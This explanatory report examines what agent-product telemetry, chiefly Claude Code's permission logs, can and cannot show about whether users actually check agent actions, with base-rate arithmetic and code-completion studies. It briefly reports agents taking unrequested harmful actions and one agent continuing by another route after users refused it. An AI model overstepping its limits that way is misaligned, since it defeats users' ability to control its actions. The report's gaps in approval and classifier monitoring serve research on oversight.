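# What product telemetry can show about whether users check AI agent actions

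## What do agent products record, and what would count as checking?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools. The model takes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, then reads the result and picks the next action. Some actions are hard to undo, so most agent products let the user step in, for example through an approval prompt before an action runs, a stop button, or a command that undoes an edit. The products also log how people use these controls as part of their telemetry, which is the record of events that software collects during use, such as prompts shown and keys pressed, with their times.

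Companies and researchers use telemetry to argue that users do, or do not, check what their agents do. Checking here means reading an action and comparing it with what the user wants or what is safe, well enough that the user could refuse a bad action. Most of the evidence comes from coding tools, and some of it may not apply to agents that handle email or invoices. The AI company Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software is unusually easy to test and review before release.

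### One session and its log

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in the code of an online shop. After reading a few files, the agent proposes to run this command:

`bash scripts/reset_db.sh`

The command runs the instructions in the file `reset_db.sh`. In this invented case, they delete everything in a database and refill it with sample records. An address in a separate settings file determines which database is reset. Usually the address points to a practice copy on the programmer's laptop, where a reset does no harm, but it can also point to a copy the whole team uses.

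The table below follows the session through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its entries reflect Anthropic's published list of the events that organisations can export from Claude Code, as of October 2026.

| Step in the session | What the log gains |
|---|---|
| The user types the request | A prompt event with the length of the text, and the text itself only if a setting allows it |
| The agent reads some files | A decision event, "accept", with the source "config": no prompt appeared |
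| A prompt for the script appears and waits | The waiting time, if someone has switched on tracing, which is off by default |
| The user answers | A decision event: accept or reject, and the kind of answer |
| The script runs | A result event: success or failure, duration, size of the output |
| The agent edits the shop's code | Another decision event, and counts of lines added and removed |
| The user closes a later prompt to stop the agent | A decision event, "reject", with the source "user_abort" |
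| The agent commits the change (saves it to the project's history) | One more on a counter of commits made through Claude Code |
| The user reverts the change by hand the next day | Nothing; only the project's own history can show it |

Most arguments about checking start from the decision event, which records the tool's name, the verdict, and one of six sources for that verdict. The source is "config" if a setting decided and "hook" if a small custom program did, and in both cases no user answered a prompt. The other four sources record what a user did at a prompt. A plain yes is "user_temporary", a yes that also saves a rule for the future is "user_permanent", a no is "user_reject", and closing the prompt without answering is "user_abort". The approval rate is the share of approval prompts that users allow, so anyone computing it has to exclude "config" and "hook" events, or file reads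 that nobody saw would count as approvals.

By default, the decision event does not include the command. An administrator who turns on detailed logging can see the command text, `bash scripts/reset_db.sh`, but not what the script deletes.

The categories also change between versions. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded certain technical failures of the prompt as "user_reject", although no user had refused anything. It now records them as "config". The number of recorded refusals could therefore fall after that update without any change in what people did.

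Many actions never reach a prompt. Some are covered by an allow-rule, a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without further prompts. Others run under auto-approve, a setting that lets actions run without asking the user. An ordinary Claude Code session records both as "config", without indicating which setting applied. Cline, another coding agent, attaches an auto-approved flag to each tool use, which makes the two easier to separate. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. People who still see a prompt for most actions have either chosen that setting or work somewhere that keeps it, so they may not resemble other users.

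Three other signals come from what the user does around and after the prompts. An interruption is when a user stops an agent while it is working. Anthropic treats interruption, like approval, as a way of supervising. Pushback is a user message that corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports that it failed. The log contains the message, or just its length, and someone has to decide whether it counts as pushback. Code survival is the share of agent-written code still present later, usually at the commit.

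Other products keep similar records. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can export user prompts, approval decisions and the results of tool use, according to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic uses the same six sources in the log of Cowork, a separate agent product, so the difficulties with the decision event also arise outside programming.

None of the Claude Code events in the table records reading. Anthropic describes its active-time metric as covering "typing and reading responses", but the user's share of that time comes from keyboard interactions, so someone who reads a script for a minute without pressing a key may add nothing to it.

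### Four kinds of approval

The word "approve" covers clicks that differ a good deal in what the user has in front of them and in what follows.

An approval prompt, which many products call a permission prompt, is a dialogue that pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses a proposed action. Microsoft's *Your first agent session* says that in Visual Studio Code, the company's code editor, the dialogue for a terminal command contains the exact command. For tool calls in general, the inputs are in details that the user has to expand, and Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* tells users to do so before they allow anything. Part of a prompt's content can therefore be hidden while the prompt is on screen.

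Approvals also vary in scope. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes options that range from a single use to the rest of the session to every future session. They can cover one exact command or every command that begins with the same words. If the programmer picks "Always Allow" for `bash scripts/reset_db.sh`, the rule matches the wording of the command, so it would still apply after a colleague rewrote the script.

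A plan approval comes earlier and covers more. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project, lists the steps it proposes, and waits. The programmer might read "reset the database, correct the discount calculation, rerun the tests" and see no problem. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* includes two ways to approve the plan among its options. One leaves the user to approve each edit by hand. The other also switches the session to auto mode, where the reset command could pass the classifier and run without the user seeing it. A count of approved plans therefore combines judgments about a summary with decisions to change settings.

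The earliest of this evidence comes from code completion, an older technology that offers inline code suggestions. As a programmer types, a few words or lines of proposed code appear at the cursor, in the file they would join. Accepting a suggestion, typically with the Tab key, inserts the text but doesn't run it. The programmer can accept first, read afterwards and then delete half of it, so accepting commits them to very little. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the programmer inserts.

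Vendors' own counts can be looser than that. GitHub's broader acceptance count for its Copilot assistant includes clicks on a Copy button but not copying with the keyboard. Coverage is also uneven, because GitHub takes most Copilot metrics from the user's editor and gets the richest data from people who have telemetry enabled there.

This measure fits agent edits badly because the agent writes straight into the files, leaving no suggestion to accept. GitHub leaves these edits out of its count of suggested lines. Where an editor does prompt users to review them, the prompt comes after the edits are made. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, edits are already on disk when the Keep and Undo buttons appear, and staging a file (marking it for the next commit) keeps its edits without a click on either button. The list of pending edits also leaves out changes made by terminal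 commands or by scripts such as `reset_db.sh`.

A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that others can review before someone merges it. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, request changes, or approve, which signals that the changes are ready to merge. Administrators can require approval before merging. The reviewer works from a diff, which shows the added and removed lines. GitHub's *Giving reviews* recommends marking each file as viewed and following a progress bar to help make the review thorough. In the example, the diff would show the corrected discount calculation but not the command the agent ran along the way, so a reviewer could read every line carefully and never learn about the database. The reviewer may be someone other than the person who ran the agent, and agents can submit approvals too.

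### What a click can be mistaken for

When the programmer clicks "Yes" at the approval prompt, the log records a shell command, "accept" and "user_temporary". People who cite such an entry as evidence of oversight may mean any of five things.

1. The action was on screen. The prompt displayed `bash scripts/reset_db.sh`. It did not display the script, so the part that matters was somewhere else.
2. The user looked at it. The programmer's eyes were on the command and not on another window.
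3. The user understood it. She knew that the script empties a database, because she had opened the file or remembered writing it.
4. The user compared it with what she wanted. She considered whether fixing a test calls for a reset, and which database the address pointed to.
5. The user decided correctly. She allowed the command because it was safe to run, or at least when it was.

Checking consists of looking, understanding and comparing. A correct decision doesn't prove that the user checked, since a programmer who allows every action without reading it is right whenever the address points to her laptop. A programmer who checks carefully can still be wrong, for instance if a colleague changed the address after she last looked.

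Dwell time is the time between the display of a prompt or suggestion and the user's response. Recording it along with the user's answer may still not show whether the user checked. Suppose four programmers all allow the reset command. The first clicks after two seconds out of habit. The second also takes two seconds, because she wrote the script that morning and set the address herself. The third takes forty seconds because he opens and reads both files. The fourth takes forty seconds because his phone rang. The second and third programmers checked, but their answers and dwell times are the same as those of the two who didn't.

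Logs record events, and checking happens in the gaps between events. (One group of researchers tried to fill those gaps for code completion by having programmers label what they had been doing.) So every conclusion about checking is an inference from behaviour, and its strength depends on a comparison:

P(record | user checked) ÷ P(record | user did not check)

How strongly a record indicates checking depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a user who checks leaves that record divided by the probability that a user who doesn't check leaves it. If both kinds of user allow a reset command equally often, the ratio is 1, and an approval carries no information about checking, however many approvals the log holds. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence about whether the user checked. Ordinary telemetry rarely supplies the two probabilities because it doesn't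 show which users checked.

A narrower aim is to find out whether users stop bad actions, regardless of what they are thinking. An action is bad here if a user who understood it would refuse it. To interpret an approval rate, researchers need both the catch rate, which is the share of bad actions that the user refuses, and the base rate, which is the share of proposed actions that are bad. An ordinary log doesn't show either rate, because the entry for the reset command is the same whether the address pointed to the laptop or to the team's copy. Researchers can get around this with planted actions, which are known bad actions, made harmless, that they show to users to test whether they refuse them.

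### Approval as a safeguard

The difference between approving an action and checking it matters because many agent systems rely on approval for security. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval at the moment of action as a security mechanism. They say this provides a strong guarantee because each sensitive action waits for explicit consent, but they warn that repeated prompts wear users down. The guarantee depends on users checking what they approve. If the programmer allows `bash scripts/reset_db.sh` without knowing what the script does, the prompt has only given her a chance to protect the database.

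Security teams and auditors face the same problem when they review actions afterwards. OpenAI presents human approval as one of its controls on Codex, and its security staff use logs that include approval decisions to tell expected behaviour from mistakes and from incidents that need escalation. If a command deletes the team's database, the log can show that it ran after an approval, and perhaps from whose account the approval came. It can't show whether the programmer knowingly accepted the loss of the data, which may determine who is blamed. In the set-up that OpenAI describes, a second agent can also approve certain requests in the user's place.

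Regulators have to decide whether to require approval at all. Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, which in its view adds friction without necessarily adding safety. It recommends focusing instead on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic infers this from telemetry on how approvals and interruptions change as users gain experience.

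## Does a high approval rate mean that users are not reading?

Anthropic has published two approval rates for Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 25, 2026) reported 93%, and the August 7, 2026 post announcing auto mode as the default reported 97%. In both posts, Anthropic argues for auto mode and treats the rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

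Anthropic acknowledges in the August post that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but writes that a rate this high "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively rather than reviewing each command". It adds that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

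The high approval rate is much weaker evidence than it seems that users approve actions without reading them. Other evidence suggests that Anthropic may well be right that they do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it. Anthropic also tested this directly with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom allowed a planted dangerous command.

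### What goes into a refusal rate

Suppose Claude Code shows a programmer 1,000 prompts. Let *b* be the base rate of bad actions among them, *d* her catch rate, and *f* her false-refusal rate, which is the share of acceptable actions she refuses.

There are 1,000 × *b* bad actions, and she refuses a fraction *d* of them. There are 1,000 × (1 − *b*) acceptable ones, and she refuses a fraction *f* of those. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives

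refusal rate = *d*·*b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)

The approval rate is one minus the left-hand side. Anthropic's August figure sets that side at 3% but leaves three unknowns on the right, so very different users can produce the same figure. The table works through three such users, with 1,000 prompts each.

| User | *b* | *d* | *f* | Bad actions refused | Acceptable actions refused | Bad actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
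| Checks perfectly | 3% | 100% | 0% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks poorly | 30% | 10% | 0% | 30 | 0 | 270 |
| Refuses at random | 10% | 3% | 3% | 3 | 27 | 97 |

All three refuse 30 prompts and approve 970. The perfect checker has an agent that rarely proposes anything bad, while the poor checker has a much worse agent and lets through nine bad actions for every one she stops. The random refuser doesn't look at the prompts. Because his *d* and *f* are equal, the base rate cancels out of the formula, and he would refuse 3% of prompts from any agent.

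The approval rate does limit how many bad actions users can have caught. Users who approve 97% of actions refuse only 3%, so the bad actions they refuse, *d*·*b*, can be at most 3% of all actions. If 10% of proposed actions were bad, the catch rate could be no higher than 30%, and users would have allowed something bad in at least 70 of every 1,000 prompts. If 3% or fewer were bad, users could have caught every one. A 97% approval rate therefore proves that users miss bad actions only if there is also evidence that more than 3% of actions are bad. Anthropic's remark that most prompts are probably safe doesn't establish this, since "most" is consistent with a base rate of either 0.1% or 30%.

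The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because either better proposals or worse checking could explain it. Refusals fell from 7% to 3% in under five months. If users refused all the bad proposals and no others, the share of bad proposals fell from 7% to 3%, which is plausible because Anthropic released newer models in between. If users refused only bad proposals but 10% of proposals were bad throughout, the share of bad proposals they caught fell from 70% to 30%, which means they got much worse at checking.

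Refusals can also mean different things. The log that Anthropic lets customers export counts closed prompts as rejections, and people can close a prompt because they have thought of something else to tell the agent. Anthropic's own figures, 97% and 3%, add up to 100%, so closed prompts must be either counted in one of them or left out, but it is unclear from either post which.

A single objection can also produce several refusals. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests in a row, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. A user who concludes that refusing is pointless may start approving requests, and the log would show the same clicks as for a user who had stopped reading. The study itself lists habit, fatigue and a need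 to keep work moving as possible reasons for repeated approval.

Anthropic's claim is about "many users", but its figure is a share of prompts, and heavy users answer more prompts than light ones. If nine people each see 10 prompts and refuse two, and a tenth sees 910 and refuses 12, together they refuse 30 of 1,000. That is again 3%, although nine of the ten refuse one prompt in five. The same 3% could also come from a few people who refuse often while the rest almost never refuse. The distribution of refusal rates across users would show which pattern is real.

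### When bad actions are rare

Suppose that one in 1,000 proposed actions is bad. A user who refuses every bad action and approves all the others would approve 99.9% of prompts, only 0.1 percentage points less than a user who approves everything without looking.

If two users refuse acceptable actions equally often, but one catches every unacceptable action and the other catches none, their approval rates differ by the base rate of unacceptable actions. At a base rate of 0.1%, almost all of the 3% of actions that Claude Code users refuse would have to be acceptable. A user who catches every unacceptable action would reach 3% by refusing about 2.9% of acceptable ones, and a user who catches none would reach it by refusing about 3.0%. A small difference in how often users refuse acceptable actions would therefore outweigh the difference between catching everything and catching nothing.

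A longer record helps only a little. The perfect checker has a 37% chance of approving 1,000 prompts in a row, because that's the chance that none of them is bad. The user who approves everything is certain to do so, and is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to produce this record. That is weak evidence for such a long record. The calculation also assumes that neither user ever refuses an acceptable action.

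The classifier behind auto mode assesses every action that reaches it, but it could still approve nearly all of them. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of benign actions, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If one action in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer with those error rates refuses about 0.5% of actions and approves 99.5%. That is higher than the approval rate that Anthropic takes as a sign of reflexive clicking in people, even though the reviewer catches most of the bad actions.

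The true share of prompts that users would have reason to refuse is hard to determine, partly because it depends on which kinds of prompt are counted. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default until August was for Claude Code to ask for approval before every file write and shell command. A programmer might want to refuse one edit in ten because the agent's solution is clumsy, and one command in several thousand because it would destroy something. An overall approval rate combines the two. If most refusals concern clumsy edits, a change in the rate could reflect the quality of the agent's code and not whether users would notice a dangerous command.

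The 52 actions show that some users catch some bad actions. Anthropic drew them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. But the company doesn't say how many fall into each group, and even those numbers wouldn't give a catch rate, because the set leaves out actions that employees approved and nobody flagged.

### Comparing commands with plans

The 39% figure looks like a control, because the same product asks users to approve both plans and individual commands, and they reject plans thirteen times as often. We would expect roughly this difference if people read plans and skimmed commands.

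People could also refuse 39% of plans and 3% of commands while reading both with the same care. A perfect checker would produce these rates if 39% of plans needed changes and 3% of commands were bad. Plans leave far more room for disagreement. A programmer can reject one because it touches too many files, uses a library she dislikes, or fixes the test when she wanted the underlying bug fixed, but she has far fewer reasons to reject a command that runs the tests.

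A rejected plan may also be an ordinary round of revision, because the only rejection option Anthropic offers is "No, keep planning", which keeps the agent in plan mode and prompts the user to say what to change. Users reject 39 plans for every 61 they approve, or about two for every three, which doesn't seem unusual for people working out what to build.

The users may also differ. Programmers can switch on plan mode for a task, so those who see a plan have often just asked for one. Under the old default, everyone got permission prompts, usually in the middle of other work.

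It's hard to ask for a sensible change to a plan without reading at least part of it, so the 39% is decent evidence that people read a fair number of plans. It's also evidence against the idea that Claude Code users approve every dialogue that appears. The figure may understate how often people read plans, since a user can open a plan in a text editor, correct it and then approve the corrected version. But the 36-point gap doesn't measure how much less people read when the prompt shows a command.

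### Splitting refusals by risk

A better comparison would use prompts of the same kind that differ in risk. Suppose somebody grades 10,000 shell commands for risk without knowing how users answered, and finds that 100 are risky. One group of users refuses 250 of the 9,900 routine commands and 50 of the risky ones. Another refuses 297 routine commands and 3 risky ones. Both groups approve 97% of the commands, but the first refuses half of the risky ones and the second refuses only 3% of them. Users who click without looking could refuse risky commands so much more often than routine ones only by luck.

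Organisations that use Claude Code could do this with their own records if they turn on detailed logging, which captures the text of both refused and accepted commands. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) applied the same principle in an experiment with simulated approvers, and reported the share of attacks they refused separately from the share of harmless lookalikes they refused. Anthropic has not published such a split for the 3%.

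Grading would take some care, because a risky command can be exactly what the user asked for, in which case approving it is correct. The risk may also not be visible in the command's text. A grader who sees only `bash scripts/reset_db.sh` can't tell which database it would empty, so would classify it the same way in every case. A user who had checked the database's address before approving would then count as having missed a risky command.

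Anthropic has used this kind of grading on a different question. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model score how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

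This analysis is more informative because it looks for harmful actions that went ahead. It suggests that manual approval lets serious harm through. But a safety system had already selected the sessions, so the 6.3% doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The analysis also compares people who chose auto mode with people who didn't, and their work may differ. And a manual-mode session can include commands that an allow-rule let through, so the user may never have seen a prompt for the harmful action. To get a catch rate, Anthropic would have to count the harmful actions that reached a prompt and find the share that users refused.

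### Which actions still reach a prompt

Allow-rules are common enough to change what any approval rate means. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. The share who allowed every shell command was 5%, and a further 43% had rules covering an interpreter, such as every command that begins with `python`. A Python script can do nearly anything that a shell command can, so the company regards these rules as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

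At some point, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is a loose measure, because a single click on one harmless command is enough to count. It is more informative that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed. Those sessions contribute almost nothing to an approval rate, however many actions the agent takes in them.

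Wang and colleagues found that commercial agents most often reduce prompts by remembering an "always allow" answer. They also rate this method the worst for long-term security, because each such click lets the agent do more without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, analysed 290 reports, 80 of which involved users who had let actions run without prompts. The study attributes this to prompts that are too frequent and give too little information.

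Removing prompts changes the approval rate by an amount that depends on which prompts are removed. Suppose a programmer sees 1,000 prompts, 60 of them for bad actions. She refuses half of the 60 and approves everything else, so her approval rate is 97%. She then writes narrow rules that automatically allow running the tests, formatting the code and a few other harmless tasks, which removes 800 prompts. She still refuses 30, but now out of 200, so her approval rate drops to 85% even though she reads the prompts as well as before. In general, if a share *s* of prompts is removed and she would have approved them all, her new refusal rate is the old one divided by (1 − *s*).

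A broad rule can raise the rate instead. Suppose that instead of the narrow rules she allows every command that begins with `python`, and that this removes 400 prompts, 50 of them for bad actions. Of the 600 prompts that remain, 10 are for bad actions, and she refuses five. Her approval rate rises to 99.2%, again without any change in how she reads, and 25 bad actions that she would have refused now run.

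Users' settings also affect whose prompts are counted. Suppose two groups of users answer the same number of prompts, and one refuses 1% while the other refuses 5%, for a combined rate of 3%. If the first group gets tired of the prompts and turns them off, the overall refusal rate rises to 5%, and users appear to have become more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often, so newcomers probably answer a disproportionate share of the remaining prompts.

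The approval rate rose between March and August, while the rules were spreading. Other things being equal, removing harmless prompts would have lowered the rate, so something else must have outweighed that effect. Broad rules may have removed the riskier prompts, newer models may have made better proposals, the mix of users answering may have changed, or users may have been clicking reflexively, as Anthropic describes. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

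The permission settings show more clearly than approvals how much of an agent's work a user checks in advance. An approval doesn't show whether the user read the command, but when a rule lets every Python command run, nobody checks those commands before they run. Allow-rules and bypassed sessions therefore set an upper limit on the share of actions that users check in advance, which the 97% approval rate does not. The user may still look at the results afterwards, or may have put the agent in an isolated container where it can do little damage, which is the only situation in which Anthropic recommends bypassing prompts.

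Fewer prompts aren't necessarily worse for safety. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated sessions in which each prompt made the next approval more likely, and found that cutting prompts helped only if those that remained were the ones that mattered. The simulation assumed this fatigue effect and did not measure it. Still, the result is a reason to look at which prompts a setting removes before judging the change by the number left or their approval rate.

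### Approvals after automated review

The switch to auto mode has removed most of the prompts that these figures describe. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans on August 14, then extended it to terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider, starting with version 2.1.283. That version was out by September 28, 2026, when the engineer Aleinikov (2026) described the new default in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans the following week, so the change is no longer limited to programming.

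In auto mode, Claude Code mostly reads files and edits files inside the project without any review, and the classifier assesses most other actions. Auto mode also suspends broad rules such as the one for `python`, so commands that used to run without a prompt now go to the classifier. Users don't answer a prompt in any of these cases.

Some people still work in manual mode. An organisation can turn auto mode off, individuals can keep a different setting, and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, start in manual mode unless someone changes it. Anthropic also recommends manually reviewing the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow that advice will be asked to approve riskier actions, on average, than users were in March, and will probably read the prompts more carefully, so their approval rate could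 rise or fall. The log records each change of permission mode, which helps analysts treat manual sessions separately.

Pooling different kinds of session can also make users' decisions look more frequent than they were. In ordinary sessions, Anthropic attributes actions under a saved rule to settings. In non-interactive runs, which a script can start with nobody at the keyboard, it logs every later match of a "don't ask again" rule under the same label as the user's original click, so one decision can appear as hundreds of approvals. Similarly, a call that matches a personal deny rule in such a run appears as a user's "No".

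Auto mode still shows a few prompts. Users and organisations can require one for particular commands or tools. Claude Code also prompts the user the first time the agent tries to use its file tools to read a file outside the project, and approving that prompt can cover all later reads. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the prompts come back until the user approves one.

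These last prompts follow a run of actions that the classifier blocked as dangerous, so the base rate could be far above that of the old prompts. But Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, in which case the user would be right to approve. A 97% approval rate here could reflect users who know their own servers or users who are fed up with being blocked, and comparing it with the 97% from August would be meaningless.

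Users can now also approve some blocked actions by writing to the agent, but the message has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Writing "you can force-push" doesn't clear the block, but naming the branch can. Such a message shows more understanding of the action than clicking "Yes" requires, but the exported log records it as an ordinary user message.

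## What did code-completion studies learn from acceptance rates?

Code-completion studies have mainly measured acceptance rates. In two 2022 studies, programmers accepted 27% and 34% of suggestions, whereas Claude Code users approve well over 90% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This difference alone does not show that programmers judged completions much more critically than they now judge an agent's commands.

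The completion studies give little support for using acceptance rates to measure whether programmers check suggestions. Programmers let many suggestions pass without considering them. They often check the ones they accept only after pressing Tab, when the log has already recorded the acceptance.

### Acceptance and perceived productivity

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub examined which log measurement best predicts how productive programmers feel. Early in 2022, they emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying out Copilot, then matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of the respondents' logs. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

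The logs follow suggestions from the moment one could appear until ten minutes after the programmer accepts it.

| Stage | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might have been appropriate | 13,085 |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 |
| Accepted and exactly unchanged after ten minutes | 241 |

Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they were shown. For the average user, 46% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after ten minutes and 76% were mostly unchanged. A suggestion counted as mostly unchanged if the number of single-character changes between it and the current text was less than a third of its length. After only 30 seconds, 36% of accepted suggestions had already changed in some way.

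The acceptance rate correlated better with the productivity score than anything else the researchers measured, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's scores. The share of accepted suggestions that persisted correlated much more weakly, from 0.07 down to zero depending on the time window and how much change the researchers allowed. This surprised them, but in hindsight they thought a suggestion could be valuable as a template to rework even if it didn't survive intact.

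The study supports treating acceptance as a rough sign that people find suggestions useful. But it didn't measure whether programmers checked the suggestions, and a programmer can feel productive without reading what she accepts. Ziegler and colleagues also note that acceptance doesn't cause productivity. In their example, a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident probably wouldn't get more done.

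There is some evidence that programmers accept suggestions by accident. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from the Microsoft teams that develop Copilot's inline suggestions, includes a small survey of heavy users. Of the sixteen who wrote comments, six described friction with the editor, including suggestions that intercepted the Tab or Enter key. If a programmer presses Tab to indent a line and the editor inserts a suggestion instead, the log records an acceptance.

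Ziegler and colleagues also found that acceptance rates varied over the week. Among users in the United States, they averaged 23.5% at weekends, 23% outside working hours on weekdays, and 21.2% during working hours. The researchers considered several possible explanations. People may pay less attention when they are relaxed, different people may have been coding at those times, or personal projects may be easier to write suggestions for.

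To separate these explanations, they modelled each user's acceptance rate based on when the user usually worked and when the suggestion appeared. The time the suggestion appeared mattered very little. Users accepted a larger share of suggestions at their usual times, so someone who normally codes on weekdays accepted a smaller share in a rare Saturday session. The weekend average was therefore higher mainly because different people were working. Anyone who finds that approvals of agent actions rise in the evening would also need to rule out a change in who is working before blaming tiredness.

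Later work also suggests that acceptance depends heavily on the developer and the project. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted suggestions tend to go to developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. This could reflect habit, or work that suits code completion, such as writing many similar tests.

### What programmers do between the logged events

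In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked programmers what they had been doing. They recruited 21 people from one large organisation and gave each a 20-minute coding task with Copilot switched on. The software recorded the screen and logged each time Copilot showed a suggestion and each time the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed the alternatives.

These events divided the recording into short segments. Right after the task, the programmer watched the segments in order and gave each one a label from a list of twelve activities, such as writing new functionality, waiting for a suggestion, or thinking about and verifying a suggestion. The researchers had refined the list in pilot sessions. Programmers could add their own labels but did so only three times. They labelled 3,137 segments. They also marked 353 as "I don't know", mostly because the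 video was unclear, and the researchers excluded these.

Programmers spent 22.4% of the average session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new functionality came second at 14%. Time spent verifying varied a lot between people, though all except one spent at least a tenth of the session on it. An ordinary log of these sessions would have shown only the keypresses around this checking.

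The labels also show what programmers were doing while a suggestion was on the screen, and how often they then accepted it.

| Activity while the suggestion was displayed | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Deferring thought for later | 98% |
| Thinking about or verifying the suggestion | 80% |
| Thinking about new code to write | 12% |
| Writing new functionality | 7% |

Overall, participants accepted 34% of suggestions. But when they stopped to look at one, they usually took it. The overall rate is low largely because Copilot often made suggestions while people were busy with something else, and they rejected these just by typing on. In code completion, a rejection is therefore weak evidence that anyone read the suggestion, and an acceptance is better evidence that the programmer at least noticed it. (Memory may exaggerate the pattern, since a programmer who sees herself accept a suggestion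 in the video may be more inclined to label the preceding seconds as verification.)

Users rarely reject suggestions explicitly in newer data too. In one experiment in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, users actively dismissed about 2% of suggestions shown as grey text in the line they were writing. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a suggestion as cancelled only if the developer presses Escape, clicks elsewhere or moves the cursor, and leaves out cases where the developer keeps typing.

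The label most relevant to checking is "deferring thought", which means that the programmer accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it but planned to do so afterwards. Participants used this label 61 times. Accepting first was sensible because Copilot displayed suggestions in grey, and accepting one turned on the normal colour highlighting, which makes code easier to read. Copilot also sometimes offered code one line at a time. A line that calls a function `cost()` is hard to judge before Copilot has suggested the function itself, so a programmer may accept several lines and then read them together. Deferred suggestions weren't noticeably longer than the ones people verified first.

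Deferral makes the time before acceptance a poor measure of the time spent checking, so Mozannar and colleagues corrected for it. They started with the time between a suggestion's display and its acceptance, which is all that a typical log contains, and added any time the programmer spent verifying the suggestion afterward. For deferred suggestions, verification immediately followed acceptance in 53% of cases, and the correction raised the average from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds. The median rose less, from about 2 to 6.5 seconds, so a few long reviews account for much of the difference.

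The correction also raised the average time for suggestions that programmers had already verified, from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds. Programmers checked 19% of these suggestions again after accepting them. The remaining 47% of deferrals are harder to interpret, because programmers may have accepted several more lines before going back, or may never have gone back.

Because deferral inflates the acceptance rate, Mozannar and colleagues recommend measures such as the share of accepted suggestions that are still in the code after, say, ten minutes. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) uses a similar measure, a "strong acceptance rate" that excludes suggestions users accept and then delete, for a tool that completes scripts for managing computer systems. These measures are consistent with the finding that persistence hardly predicts how productive people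 feel, because a programmer can be glad of a suggestion that she then rewrites.

### What an edit implies about the moment of acceptance

The labelled sessions can be used to work out how well a later edit indicates whether a suggestion was checked earlier. Participants edited an accepted suggestion with probability 0.18 if they had verified it first and 0.53 if they had deferred. Applying these figures to a log also requires the rate of deferral. Suppose that programmers defer on 20% of the suggestions they accept, an illustrative figure close to the study's own rate of about 18% (61 deferrals against roughly 348 acceptances).

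Out of 1,000 accepted suggestions, the programmers would then defer on 200 and verify 800 first.

| | Edited | Not edited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 106 | 94 | 200 |
| Verified first | 144 | 656 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 edited suggestions, 106 had been deferred, so seeing an edit raises the probability of deferral from 20% to about 42%. Of the 750 unedited ones, 94 had been deferred, so seeing no edit lowers it to about 13%. An edit is about 2.9 times as likely after a deferral as after verification, and the absence of an edit is about 0.57 times as likely.

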